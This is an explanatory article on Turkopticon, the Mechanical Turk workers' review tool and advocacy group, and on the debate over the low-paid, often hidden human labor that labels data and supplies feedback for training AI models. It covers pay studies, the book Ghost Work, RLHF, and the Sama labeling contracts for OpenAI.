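# Turkopticon and the debate over the hidden human labor behind AI

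## Mechanical Turk and the tool its workers used to rate employers, 2005 to 2018

Turkopticon is an organization of people who did small paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace that Amazon ran from November 2005 until 30 September 2026. It began in 2008 as a website and browser add-on for reviewing the people who posted the tasks, and became a worker-led advocacy group in 2019. It figures in debates about artificial intelligence because much of its members' work was data work, the paid human labor of making, labeling, checking or filtering the data that software and AI systems use. For example, Fei-Fei Li's research group hired workers on Mechanical Turk to label the photographs in ImageNet, a dataset the group published in 2009, which was used to train a generation of image-recognition systems.

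The workers called themselves Turkers. Amazon called the people and organizations that posted tasks requesters, and they ranged from graduate students to Google and LinkedIn. The size of the workforce was uncertain. Amazon reported more than 500,000 workers in 2011, but *Operating an employer reputation system*, a 2016 paper by Turkopticon's two founders, Silberman and Irani, cites outside estimates of about 50,000 active workers, roughly three-quarters of them in the United States.

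### How a task reached a worker

Amazon first built Mechanical Turk for its own use. Vendors kept uploading separate catalog entries for the same product. Amazon's engineers could not write software that reliably spotted the duplicates, so they made a site where employees could look for them in spare moments. It worked well enough that Amazon added a way to pay people and opened the site to outsiders.

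Amazon named Mechanical Turk after an eighteenth-century chess automaton with a human player hidden in its cabinet. The new service's slogan, "artificial artificial intelligence", made the same joke. A programmer could send a question and get an answer as if from a very clever program, but a person had supplied it. In a 2006 lecture at MIT, Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, called the commercial idea "human-as-a-service".

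A requester began by making a form, such as a photographed receipt with boxes for the prices, and setting the payment and the qualifications a worker needed. Software could also do this through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send instructions to another. The task then appeared in a public list. A Turker previewed it, accepted it, filled in the form within the time limit and submitted it. The requester, or the requester's software, then approved or rejected the work. Approval released the payment, and if the requester did nothing, Amazon automatically approved the work within 30 days. If the requester rejected the work, the Turker was not paid, but the requester kept the work and the right to use it. Most tasks paid less than 50 cents.

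Software could evaluate work as well as assign it. Silberman and Irani describe a program that sends the same photograph to two Turkers and pays both if their labels match. If the labels differ, the program asks a third Turker, pays the two who agree and rejects the other's work, even though that worker may have been right.

Turkers had to agree that they were independent contractors before they could work. Contractors have no claim to the minimum wage, overtime pay or other employment protections. Amazon's terms required requesters to pay for work done to their "reasonable satisfaction" but did not define "reasonable", and Amazon declined to take part in any dispute. A Turker with a grievance could write to the requester, who did not have to reply.

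It is unclear whether the contractor label would have held up in court. *Turkopticon*, a 2013 conference paper by Irani and Silberman, cites a 1985 case about people who looked up telephone numbers at home for a fixed sum per name. The company had hired them as contractors, but the courts decided they were employees with a right to the minimum wage. In 2012 a worker named Christopher Otey brought a similar claim against CrowdFlower, a firm that passed its clients' tasks on to Turkers. The parties settled in 2015 without a ruling on the question.

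### Approval ratings and mass rejections

When a requester rejected a task, the Turker lost her pay for it and her approval rating fell. The rating was the share of her submitted tasks that requesters had accepted. Requesters set a minimum rating for their tasks, and Mechanical Turk hid those tasks from anyone below it.

Take an invented Turker who has submitted 1,000 tasks and had 990 approved, a rating of 99%. A requester now rejects 57 more. She has 990 approvals out of 1,057, and her rating drops to 93.7%. To get back to 99% she needs *x* further approvals, with no rejections along the way, such that

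(990 + *x*) / (1,057 + *x*) = 0.99

which gives *x* = 5,643. At the 99% level every rejection takes 99 approvals to cancel. If each task lasts a minute, she has about 94 hours of flawless work ahead of her, and she must find it among the tasks that her lower rating still lets her see.

A Turker could easily receive fifty-seven rejections at once, because requesters posted tasks in batches of hundreds or thousands, and a Turker might finish a hundred from one batch before the first verdict arrived. A mass rejection occurred when a single requester rejected all or most of a large batch. The cause might be fraud or a bug in the script that checked the answers, and Turkers couldn't tell which. Requesters did need some defense against people who clicked at random for money, and Silberman and Irani accept that the power to reject work provided one. But they object that it "effectively legalized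 wage theft", because nobody could distinguish theft from ordinary use of the feature.

### Reviews beside every task

In 2008 Lilly Irani and M. Six Silberman, both trained in computer science and engineering, posted a task on Mechanical Turk that asked Turkers to write a workers' bill of rights. Of the 67 who answered, 35 felt that requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily, and 26 wanted faster payment. Only seven mentioned a minimum wage or a minimum payment per task. Several asked for a union, while several others volunteered that they disliked unions. The answers can't be generalized to the whole workforce, since they came only from people who happened to take the task, but the shared complaints gave Irani and Silberman a basis for further work.

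They finished a prototype in October 2008 and launched it in January 2009, so sources give either year for Turkopticon's founding. The tool was meant to make requesters feel watched, and its name plays on the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether the guard is watching.

A Turker installed the add-on in Firefox or Chrome and carried on using Mechanical Turk. Whenever she opened the task list, the add-on searched the page for requesters' ID numbers and put a small button beside each name. Resting the pointer on the button brought up the average ratings from other Turkers, with a link to their written comments. She could then take the task or skip it. Afterwards she could open a review form, with the requester's ID already filled in, and give up to five points for each of four qualities:

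- **Communicativity:** how responsive the requester was to messages and concerns.
- **Generosity:** how well the task paid for the time it took.
- **Fairness:** how fairly the requester approved or rejected work.
- **Promptness:** how quickly approval and payment came.

The form also required a comment. Irani and Silberman kept the four scores separate because Turkers wanted different things from an employer; some cared a great deal about quick payment and others hardly at all. The site showed only part of a reviewer's email address to guard against retaliation, but it linked each review to that person's others so that readers could judge how far to trust the reviewer.

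Turkopticon would have been useless without reviews, so the company that later became CrowdFlower paid Turkers to write the first 300. At the time of the 2013 paper, people had installed the add-on over 7,000 times. By January 2016, about 35,000 people used it, and the website had 56,000 accounts and 290,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters. By 2016, CrowdFlower had received more low ratings than any other requester.

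### The argument about invisible workers

Irani and Silberman wanted to do more than help Turkers choose tasks. In their 2013 paper, they argue that "human computation", the practice of routing parts of a program's work through people, relies on keeping those people out of sight. They start from the API, which lets a programmer use a web service without knowing which machine runs it or who maintains that machine. Mechanical Turk extended this convenient ignorance to the people doing the work. Requesters could think of themselves as builders of new technology and never have to consider what sort of employers they were.

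Scale also made individual workers easy to ignore. Dahn Tamir, a requester who posted tasks in large volumes, told Irani that the time spent reading a worker's email cost more than the task had paid. The head of a crowdsourcing start-up said his team took a flood of complaints as a sign that its algorithm needed adjusting, but rarely went back to change the decisions people had complained about. Turkers could not see one another on the site. A worker who objected could leave, but Amazon would hardly notice with tens of thousands of others available. In *Interrupting invisibilities, bridging worlds*, an essay of about 2013, the founders wrote under the merged surname Irani-Silberman that Mechanical Turk "works by keeping worlds apart".

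The founders meant the reviews to interrupt this by showing Turkers how a requester had treated other Turkers and by making requesters aware that their conduct was on public record. Some requesters began to ask why nobody was doing their tasks, and ended up talking to the workers.

The argument is persuasive about how the design favored requesters, but it is harder to establish that human computation *relies* on invisibility. The evidence came from the founders' own involvement, informal surveys, and interviews and conversations with requesters, and some of what they saw counts against that claim. Requesters who joined the Turkers' online forums and answered questions there earned goodwill that helped them through technical failures. CrowdFlower's chief executive promoted Turkopticon because he expected a better-informed market to work better. Hidden workers suited many requesters, but the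 marketplace could evidently run with workers somewhat more visible. The reviews also revealed far more about requesters than about Turkers, who stayed hidden behind partly obscured email addresses.

### Testing the reviews

Anyone could post anything on Turkopticon, so its value depended on whether the ratings matched how requesters behaved. Three economists at the University of Minnesota set out to test this, in work that Silberman and Irani date to the summer of 2014. *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, 2020) reports two experiments.

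One experiment measured pay. A research assistant with the add-on installed picked tasks, in random order, from requesters with good ratings, bad ratings or none. A second assistant, who could not see the ratings, did the tasks. Counting rejected work as zero, well-rated requesters paid $2.83 an hour and the others just under $2.00, a difference of about 40%. Well-rated requesters rejected 1.4% of the work and badly rated ones 7.5%, but nonpayment explained only about a fifth of the difference in pay. The rest came from longer tasks, which Turkers could not easily spot from the posted price.

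In the other experiment, the economists created 36 fictitious requesters. They posted eight to twelve Turkopticon reviews for each of 24 requesters, good for 12 and bad for the other 12, and left the remaining 12 without reviews. All the reviews were modeled on genuine ones. Over three days, the requesters took turns, an hour at a time, offering 20 cents for listing the alcoholic drinks on a grocery receipt. Those with good reviews received completed work 84% faster than those with bad reviews, with no significant difference in accuracy.

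On the third afternoon, a Turker posted the 24 reviewed names on Reddit and suggested that the reviews were fake. The economists then disclosed the experiment and promised to pay everybody. The 84% figure excludes the last 12 hours. Silberman and Irani understandably call the study "ethically fraught", since it planted at least 192 false reviews in a tool that people used to protect their income.

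The experiments show that the ratings were informative and that Turkers acted on them. When the economists asked 100 Turkers how they judged an unfamiliar requester, 55 named Turkopticon. The study cannot show whether the tool raised pay across Mechanical Turk, because it compared requesters with one another and the better tasks were in limited supply. If all Turkers had followed the ratings, they would have competed for the same tasks. Avoiding badly rated requesters was not enough to earn more, since unrated requesters paid no more per hour. The $2.83 hourly wage was about two-fifths of the federal minimum.

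The evidence on deterrence is even weaker. Badly rated requesters still got their work done, but more slowly, and at the time they could start again under a new name by filling in some forms. Benson and colleagues also looked at seven occasions when Turkopticon's server failed. During these outages, little-known requesters with good ratings lost workers and well-known ones gained them. Badly rated requesters saw little change, presumably because their workers had never used the tool.

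### The founders' doubts

Some of the sharpest criticism of Turkopticon came from the people who ran it. Silberman and Irani report that a minority of reviewers wrote most of the reviews. In an average month, about 1,000 Turkers posted about 5,000 reviews, but most of those Turkers posted only one. Reviewers also disagreed about what the ratings meant. A task that paid the equivalent of $2 an hour might seem generous to a worker in India and insulting to one in the United States. In late 2013, one Turker complained on Reddit about "incompetent users" who gave top marks to pay of $1 an hour. A new form drafted in 2015 asked for facts such as minutes worked and days until payment, but it was still not in use in early 2016.

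One Turker published a graduate student's personal details under a bad review, and the student reported receiving threatening messages, sometimes dozens in a day. The founders also heard of Turkers who threatened to post bad reviews unless they were paid for work that both sides knew was poor, and of requesters who reviewed themselves.

Volunteers ran Turkopticon, and the work wore them out. Experienced Turkers moderated the site, Silberman did most of the programming, and academic research grants covered costs. The server slowed as use grew. In 2013 the founders discovered that a Turker known as Miku had been quietly running a backup copy of the site for when theirs was slow.

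Contributions like Miku's rarely made the news. Irani and Silberman (2016), in *Stories We Tell About Labor*, count 15 press articles between 2009 and 2015 and describe a common plot, which Turkers had pointed out to them, in which some technologists created a digital sweatshop and others arrived to fix it. The founders call this the "design savior complex". That plot left out the Turkers who ran the forums and wrote most of the software that other Turkers relied on. Kristy Milland, who ran the forum Turker Nation, noticed that articles meant to shock readers with pay of $1 or $2 an hour also attracted new requesters who expected to pay that little. The founders began to refuse interviews unless the journalist also spoke to workers. They also turned down a start-up that offered to buy Turkopticon, because Turkers had produced much of the tool's value.

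Amazon did not change its rules on rejection. The founders had hoped that the company would build its own safeguards, and they conceded in their 2013 paper that Turkopticon "sustains and legitimizes" Mechanical Turk by making it safer to use. When Amazon's executives were asked why they did not repair the system, they answered that "the community" handled the problems, and Irani and Silberman recall that they cited Turkopticon as one example. Amazon knew every requester's exact rejection rate and could have shown it beside each task. At least one Turker asked for this, but Amazon had not done it by early 2016. Roughly a decade after the first bill-of-rights task, Turkopticon, by then led by workers, surveyed Turkers and found that mass rejections were still their main complaint.

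## Ghost Work and the workers' takeover of Turkopticon, 2019 to 2021

In 2019 Turkopticon's founders began handing it over to the Turkers who used it. The same year Mary Gray, an anthropologist, and Siddharth Suri, a computer scientist, published *Ghost Work*, a book about people who do small tasks online. Both efforts were meant to improve conditions for these workers, but the takeover started with the workers, while *Ghost Work* mainly proposed changes for companies and lawmakers to make.

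### What Gray and Suri argued

Over five years, Gray and Suri (2019) and their team conducted more than 200 interviews, collected tens of thousands of survey responses from workers in the United States and India, and ran dozens of experiments. They studied four platforms: Mechanical Turk; the Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS), which Microsoft built for its own tasks; LeadGenius, a start-up that finds sales leads; and Amara, a nonprofit site for translating and captioning videos. Both authors worked at Microsoft, but this does not seem to have softened the book much. The summary on Microsoft's own page for the book says that ghost workers usually earn less than the legal minimum for traditional jobs.

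The title of *Ghost Work* refers to paid work that software hands out on demand, that customers don't know about, and that employment law has no category for. Some of this work produces the data that software learns from. Justin, a stay-at-home father, labeled furniture pictures of the kind used to train search engines, and had to look up what a camelback couch was before he could label one. Other tasks involve cases that software can't resolve. Social media companies used automatic filters to remove what they could, and sent the doubtful pictures to people.

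Gray and Suri expected such work to persist as AI improved. When a company automates part of a service, the software fails on some cases, and the company pays people to handle them. Their answers help train the software. Once it can handle those cases, engineers attempt something harder and need people again. Gray and Suri call the gap between what people and computers can do the "last mile". Each attempt to close it creates new tasks, which they call the "paradox of automation's last mile". The pattern is plausible, but it offers workers less security than it may seem to. Even if companies keep needing people, they may not need the same people, need as many of them, or pay them as much. Gray and Suri also describe the tasks as temporary.

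Joan, one of the Turkers in the book, had moved in with her 81-year-old mother in Houston to look after her. Some of her best-paid tasks involved judging pictures that users of sites such as Twitter and Match.com had flagged as offensive. After years of practice, she could earn about $40 in a ten-hour day, or $4 an hour, while the federal minimum wage was $7.25. But she could stop working when she chose, which matters to someone caring for a parent.

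Gray and Suri take that freedom seriously. They call on-demand work "neither inherently good nor bad", and argue that it becomes ghost work when the law leaves it undefined and companies hide it from the customers who benefit. Many of the people they met compared it with the other jobs open to them, such as shop or fast-food work with unpredictable shifts. Kumuda, a Turker in Chennai from a lower Hindu caste, made about $350 a month, more than anyone else in her town. Lakshya, an engineer paralyzed from the waist down in a road accident, turned to UHRS after employers had rejected him for at least a year, because nobody online would see his disability.

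Workers also differed greatly in how much they worked. *Ghost Work* distinguishes "experimentalists", who try a platform and soon leave, from "regulars", who work a few hours now and then, and "always-on" workers like Joan, who make it a full-time job. As a rule of thumb, 20% of the workers do 80% of the work. This affects nearly every statistic about Turkers, since a survey that counts every worker equally will mostly describe people who do rather little.

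### The book's remedies

*Ghosts in the Shell*, the legal scholar Matt Bodie's 2019 review for Jotwell, lists the reforms in the conclusion of *Ghost Work*. Most require someone other than the workers to act. Platforms would make it easier for workers to talk and collaborate, and would let them take their ratings and work history elsewhere. Platforms and their clients would follow a "good work code". Governments would redefine employment and provide a safety net, through public benefits or a universal basic income. Unions or similar bodies would match workers with jobs and take up grievances, especially over pay. In their introduction, Gray and Suri also urge consumers to demand that companies disclose when people are doing work that looks automatic.

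Bodie found the proposal on employment law frustratingly vague. *Ghost Work* calls for a definition of employment that does not center on full-time work, but specifies little else. He suggests it could have started from the federal minimum-wage law, which already defines employing someone broadly, as to "suffer or permit to work". The gap is serious for Turkers, whose contractor status kept them outside that law.

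The introduction to *Ghost Work* briefly describes workers who swap information about requesters, share ways of doing difficult tasks and keep one another awake while they wait for new ones. Neither the introduction nor the chapter on why people do ghost work mentions Turkopticon. Gray and Suri give a later chapter to collaboration. They see obstacles to turning workers' help for one another into organizing, because the workers have no common workplace, hours or professional identity.

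### Forty workers and a vote

Irani had the same difficulty. A decade of shared reviews had not led to an organized campaign against Amazon's rules, and she felt that Amazon was exploiting her work on the tool. *Turkopticon: From Software to Worker Organizing* (Irani, 2025) describes how she responded. She has a personal stake in the account, but a Turkopticon organizer reviewed it, and it covers failures as well as successes.

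In 2019 she received a grant to rebuild the software so that workers could maintain it, and to hire an organizer. She invited everyone who had ever contributed to Turkopticon to workshops on its future, and forty workers took part. The group decided to spend the money on training Turkers and their allies to organize instead of hiring an organizer, because Turkers knew their own scattered workforce best. The Employee Rights Center, a workers' support organization in San Diego, mentored the organizers and handled the finances, since the university's systems were badly suited to paying workers.

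The workshops led to a core committee that included workers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Venezuela. Allies such as Irani could take part, but only Turkers could vote on key decisions. The committee's mission, adopted by consensus, was to organize mutual aid, resources and advocacy that would "make Amazon Mechanical Turk work a good job" while improving conditions for all workers. Turkers would work out together what counted as a good job. Sherry Stanley, who lived on a farm in West Virginia, became the first Turker to serve as lead organizer.

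Control of the software was harder to transfer. The committee moved Turkopticon from university servers to its own, but the code still needed maintenance. Irani recruited two Turkers to learn web programming, with a graduate student as tutor. They soon found that the site depended on many layers of code in different languages, which would take years to master. She then hired two undergraduates to try to build a similar site from ready-made products. The cheap publishing tools suited online shops better than a database of reviews, and Airtable was flexible enough but cost too much. In the end, volunteer engineers maintained the code under the Turkers' direction.

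The takeover gave workers much more power than the reforms proposed in *Ghost Work* would have, but only over Turkopticon itself. Forty people who had already contributed to Turkopticon could not claim to represent every Turker, but Turkers now decided what the group would ask for, and their allies could not outvote them. However, Amazon still wrote the rules on rejection, and requesters still set the pay. Gray and Suri's reforms would have changed those rules, but only if companies and legislators adopted them, and workers would have had little means of forcing them to apart from the proposed unions.

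### What Turkers earned

The argument that requesters exploited Turkers is largely about low pay, and hourly pay depends on which minutes count as work. A task that pays $1 and takes ten minutes pays $6 an hour. If the Turker also spent five minutes finding the task, counting that time lowers her pay to $4 an hour.

Several groups tried to measure what Turkers actually earned. For *Research in the Crowdsourcing Age* (2016), Pew Research Center paid 3,370 Turkers to answer a questionnaire. The sample was whoever took the task, since nobody outside Amazon had a list of workers. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, also surveyed workers in 2015. For *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2017), Hara, Adams and colleagues avoided relying on memory by logging 3.8 million tasks through a browser add-on that workers had chosen to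 install. For *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?* (2023), Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues sent survey invitations in December 2019 and March 2020 to random samples of Americans who had recently done tasks. They also calculated pay from the records of CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers run online studies.

| Source | Workers covered | Hourly pay | Dependence on the money |
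|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 3,370 in the US, self-selected | 52% of those asked reported less than $5 | 25% got all or most of their income from it |
| ILO, as cited by Moss and colleagues (pay) and Irani (dependence) | Surveyed in 2015 | About $5 | Most used it to pay for necessities |
| Hara and colleagues | 2,676 add-on users, country unknown | Median $1.77 to $2.11, depending on the method; 4% above $7.25 | Not measured |
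| Moss and colleagues | 4,094 in the US, randomly invited | Mean of $6.85 in late 2019, from company records | 20% used it for essential expenses |

Much of the gap between the $2 figure, which Moss and colleagues dismiss as an outlier, and other estimates comes from different ways of averaging. In the log that Hara and colleagues collected, the average worker earned $95.96 over 54 hours, or $1.78 an hour. About 17 of those hours went on tasks that the worker accepted and then returned unfinished, for no pay. The log does not record why; the instructions may have been unclear, or the form broken. Excluding those hours raises the figure to $2.61. Some of them probably should be excluded, because half of the returned tasks lasted under 30 seconds while the average was over six minutes, which suggests that some people left tasks open and walked away. But the $1.78 also leaves out time between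 tasks, and even the researchers' alternative calculation counted only gaps of less than a minute, so it missed longer searches for work.

The same log gives $5.66 an hour when averaged over tasks instead of workers, close to the $5.48 that Moss and colleagues calculate for late 2015. But averaging over tasks can badly mislead. If a Turker spends one minute on a task that pays $12 an hour and 59 minutes on one that pays $1 an hour, the average of the two rates is $6.50, but she has earned $1.18. The CloudResearch figures also leave out time spent searching, and they cover research studies, whereas Hara and colleagues logged over 300,000 data-transcription tasks with a median rate of $1.24 an hour.

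The $2 estimate is a doubtful guide to what an experienced American Turker made, and Joan's $4 may be closer. The typical add-on user logged only about six hours, so beginners count heavily in the estimate, and experienced Turkers may have seen no need for the tool. The log also doesn't show how many of the workers lived in India, where the American minimum wage is a poor yardstick. Even so, none of these sources puts the typical Turker's pay at the federal minimum.

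Rejected work accounted for very little of the unpaid time. Requesters rejected 0.6% of the tasks whose outcome Hara and colleagues could see, and Moss and colleagues' respondents reported a median of 1%. But these averages are a poor guide to what a mass rejection could do to one Turker's approval rating.

### Whether choosing the work makes it fair

Turkers were free to leave, but many evidently did not want to. In Moss and colleagues' first survey, 56% described Mechanical Turk as paid leisure, 37% as part-time work and fewer than 8% as full-time work. About 60% were satisfied with the pay and 90% with the level of stress. At their current earnings, most preferred it to an ordinary job in a shop or restaurant, as did almost three-quarters of those who treated it as full-time work. Respondents described their finances much as other Americans did.

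All the authors were affiliated with CloudResearch, which had a commercial interest in the answer, as they disclose. Still, some of their results were unflattering. About 65% of respondents felt underpaid, compared with 43% of Americans in a Gallup poll. A person can enjoy a task and not need the money, yet still think the requester pays too little. The sample also leaned toward people whom Gray and Suri would call experimentalists, since about 35% of it had completed fewer than 100 tasks. But that can't fully explain the results, because even among the most experienced group, more than a third called the work leisure and no more than a fifth called it a full-time job.

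Some workers objected to being protected by a minimum wage. Mankar, Shah and Lease (2017), in *Design Activism for Minimum Wage Crowd Work*, posted a task, told everyone who accepted it that they could not do it because it paid less than their local minimum wage, and offered to pay them for their opinions on this policy instead. Among 241 Americans who replied, 50% opposed the policy and 23% supported it. Among 63 Indians, 49% supported it and 24% opposed it. "If I'm willing to work for less, I should have the option," one worker wrote. The difference between the countries is probably due in part to their minimum wages. The researchers put India's at $0.28 an hour, so the policy would have excluded Indian workers from few tasks and Americans from many.

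Turkopticon's committee had to work with this disagreement. Irani writes that no figure for a fair minimum wage would have had broad support, and that even asking about one could start what Turkers called "mega-drama". The committee began with the issue of mass rejections, which nearly everyone opposed, and left the harder questions until workers had built more trust.

Stanley had little freedom to choose. She took up the work when she had no transport and the local coal mines were closing. "You may think everyone has a choice; I didn't," she wrote in 2021. *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* (2022) cites several studies and reports of people who did such tasks because they could find no other work. Gray and Suri conclude that workers' willingness to put up with the drawbacks reflects the other jobs available more than the merits of this one. Williamson (2016), in Brookings'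 *Can crowdsourcing be ethical?*, considered the system exploitative. As a graduate student, she had paid hundreds of Americans living in poverty about $2 an hour, with her university's approval.

The American surveys suggest that between a fifth and a quarter of Turkers depended heavily on the money. The ILO found that most used it for necessities, which suggests a higher share, though the difference may come from who answered or how the question was worded. Either way, the fact that most Turkers were content is a weak defense of low pay, because requesters usually offered everyone the same price and could not tell a hobbyist from someone behind on the rent.

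### Whether Turkers were ghosts

The word "ghost" revived the argument that Irani and Silberman had made about invisibility in 2013, and it is open to a similar objection, because many Turkers knew one another well. In an endorsement on the website for Gray and Suri's book, the political scientist Margaret Levi writes that these workers are known "neither to each other or to us". But Stanley joined a Facebook group whose members posted the best-paid tasks every day and tagged people who might want them, and she compared it to having an office crew. A smaller group that she and others split off from it eventually passed 2,300 members. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *'Ghost Work' in Modi's India* notes in a review of the book that Facebook groups served as online coworking spaces in India, although coordination was improvised and the platforms were not built for organizing.

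Not every worker disliked the label. Rochelle LaPlante, a digital labor activist, endorsed the book as "one of the millions of hidden workers of the world". The label fits how workers appeared to customers and requesters. Suri had run experiments on such platforms for years while knowing almost nothing about the people taking part, and when Gray asked requesters what they knew about their workers, some asked why they would want to know. But "ghost" is misleading about the workers' relationships with each other, which Turkopticon's new organizers could build on. The organizers could visit existing forums and try to win over moderators, although old quarrels made some Turkers afraid to discuss organizing there.

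Being unseen could also protect workers. A requester who saw only an ID number could not easily turn Kumuda away for being a woman or Lakshya for being disabled. Gray and Suri acknowledge this advantage, but add that the ID number could also make requesters forget they were hiring a person.

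## Human labor in training language models, 2020 to 2026

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text, but that alone does not make them good assistants. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could continue almost any passage, but it often failed to do what a user asked and was prone to producing violent, sexist and racist text. To make such models fit to sell, companies paid people, including some Turkers, to show the models how to answer.

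Critics often treat this as a single kind of work, but companies were paying for at least three:

- **Writing example answers.** A worker reads a request and writes the reply that the model should give.
- **Comparing answers.** A worker reads two or more of the model's replies to the same request and picks the best one or ranks them.
- **Labeling harmful text.** A worker reads passages about, say, murder or sexual abuse and marks what kind of harm each contains. Engineers use the labels to train a filter, which is separate from the chatbot.

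Comparisons of pay can be misleading when they merge different kinds of work. Williams and Miceli (2023), in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, contrast American contractors who earned $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT with Kenyans who earned less than $2 for "similar tasks". But they add that the Kenyans had to sort through descriptions of torture and child sexual abuse. That makes the Kenyans' low pay harder to defend, but it also means the two figures are pay for different jobs.

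### From a worker's choice to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's comparisons of its answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that workers had written to about 13,000 prompts. Workers then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 other prompts from best to worst. Ranking saves time because four ranked answers yield six pairs to learn from and nine yield 36.

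The pairs went into training a second model, the reward model. It reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, *r*, the answer's score. The scores are meant to predict which of two answers a worker would choose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a worker prefers A. If A scores 1 point more than B, it predicts 73%. If the worker then chooses A, training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If she chooses B, training moves them toward each other by a larger amount, because the prediction was further off.

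From then on, the reward model graded answers in place of the workers. InstructGPT wrote an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm adjusted InstructGPT to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept InstructGPT close to the version trained on written examples, since it might otherwise have produced strange answers that scored well but weren't good. OpenAI repeated this process for 256,000 answers without human grading.

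Workers preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Ouyang and colleagues caution that the model had learned the preferences of a particular group, mostly their own workers and researchers, rather than "human values" in general.

### Who made the comparisons

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. It tested applicants on how well they spotted sensitive text, how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings and how carefully they answered delicate questions. Nineteen of those hired filled in an anonymous survey. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. Seventeen of the 19 agreed that the pay was fair, and all of them found the instructions clear. OpenAI ran the survey itself and about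 half the contractors didn't reply, but the answers don't suggest sweatshop conditions.

Anthropic, which later released the chatbot Claude, recruited workers on Mechanical Turk. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company invited Americans with Amazon's "Masters" qualification to chat with an experimental assistant. At each turn, workers saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke the assistant into saying something offensive or dangerous and chose the *more* harmful reply, so that the researchers could train the model to avoid such replies. The datasets contain about 160,000 comparisons. Turkers supplied about 80% of the data, and workers from Upwork supplied the rest.

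In a statement that Irani quotes, Sherry Stanley of Turkopticon had told people who worked on machine learning that their company or university "probably hires workers like me". Anthropic did hire such workers, and it used their work directly in RLHF.

However, a few Turkers did most of this work. Early in the project, about 20 people had produced around 80% of the data, an even steeper concentration than Gray and Suri's rule of thumb. Anthropic later kept a group of about 30 for its most important tasks, half of them Turkers, and had a larger pool of Turkers mainly try to provoke bad answers. The models were experimental, so the paper does not establish that Turkers' choices trained any version of Claude that Anthropic sold.

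These Turkers had an unusually good requester. The researchers tried to pay well above California's minimum wage, gave bonuses when the software failed, and talked to their regular workers every day in a group chat. When workers pointed out that one model was slow to reply, the researchers raised the rate. But in the instructions for provoking the assistant, the researchers told Turkers that the project was confidential and that they should not share any details.

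### Sama and the filter for ChatGPT

The best-known human labor behind ChatGPT was the labeling of toxic text by workers in Kenya, which involved neither Turkers nor RLHF. In the TIME investigation *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reported that in November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi. About three dozen Kenyan workers labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI confirmed that their work helped remove toxic text from training data and contributed to a tool for detecting such text, which it eventually built into ChatGPT.

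Perrigo had payslips and hundreds of pages of internal documents, and interviewed four of the workers. Sama and OpenAI disputed some of what he found:

| | Workers and documents | Sama or OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74, according to Sama |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70, according to Sama |
| Counseling | Rare and unhelpful | Therapists available at any time, according to Sama |
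| Responsibility | OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work | Sama managed pay and counseling, according to OpenAI |

The evidence on pay is strong. Even by Sama's account, the lowest-paid workers earned less than Nairobi's minimum wage for a receptionist, $1.52 an hour. Sama replied that the $12.50 an hour OpenAI paid it also had to cover benefits, supervisors and infrastructure. The evidence of psychological harm is weaker because it comes from four anonymous people. All four said the work had scarred them, and one described recurring visions of a scene he had read.

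Sama canceled the contracts in February 2022, eight months early. It said that OpenAI had asked it, for a separate project, to collect images that included illegal material. OpenAI called this a miscommunication. Employees said managers attributed the cancellation to TIME's exposé that month of Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Most of the labelers moved to projects without their $70 monthly bonus for handling explicit content, and the others lost their jobs. One labeler recalled, "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families."

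Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported that Sama was winding down, according to a letter to its creditors. By then the Sama workers' rates were five years old, and they are a poor guide to what AI companies pay in general. But Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, found that Kenyans were still underpaid for training AI, moderating content and working behind sex chatbots.

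### Pay, secrecy and sudden loss of work

American data workers earned far more than the Kenyans at Sama, but many had similar complaints. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports a 2025 survey of 160 data workers in the United States. They included raters of search results and chatbot answers, content moderators and some Turkers. The median wage was $15 an hour, roughly twice what Turkers had averaged on research studies in 2019, and the median respondent was paid for 29 hours a week. But 26% of respondents spent more than eight hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said their employer paid them for waiting. Eight unpaid hours a week would reduce a typical respondent's pay to $11.76 an hour.

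Nearly a third had been suspended, usually without pay. Seventy percent said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 62% had no mental-health support from the company. These percentages may overstate the problems, because the organizers recruited through social media and workers' networks, where people with a grievance were more likely to see the survey and answer it. The wage figure is easier to believe, since the Guardian's *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart* reports pay of $16 to $21 an hour for people who rated Google's AI through a contractor, GlobalLogic.

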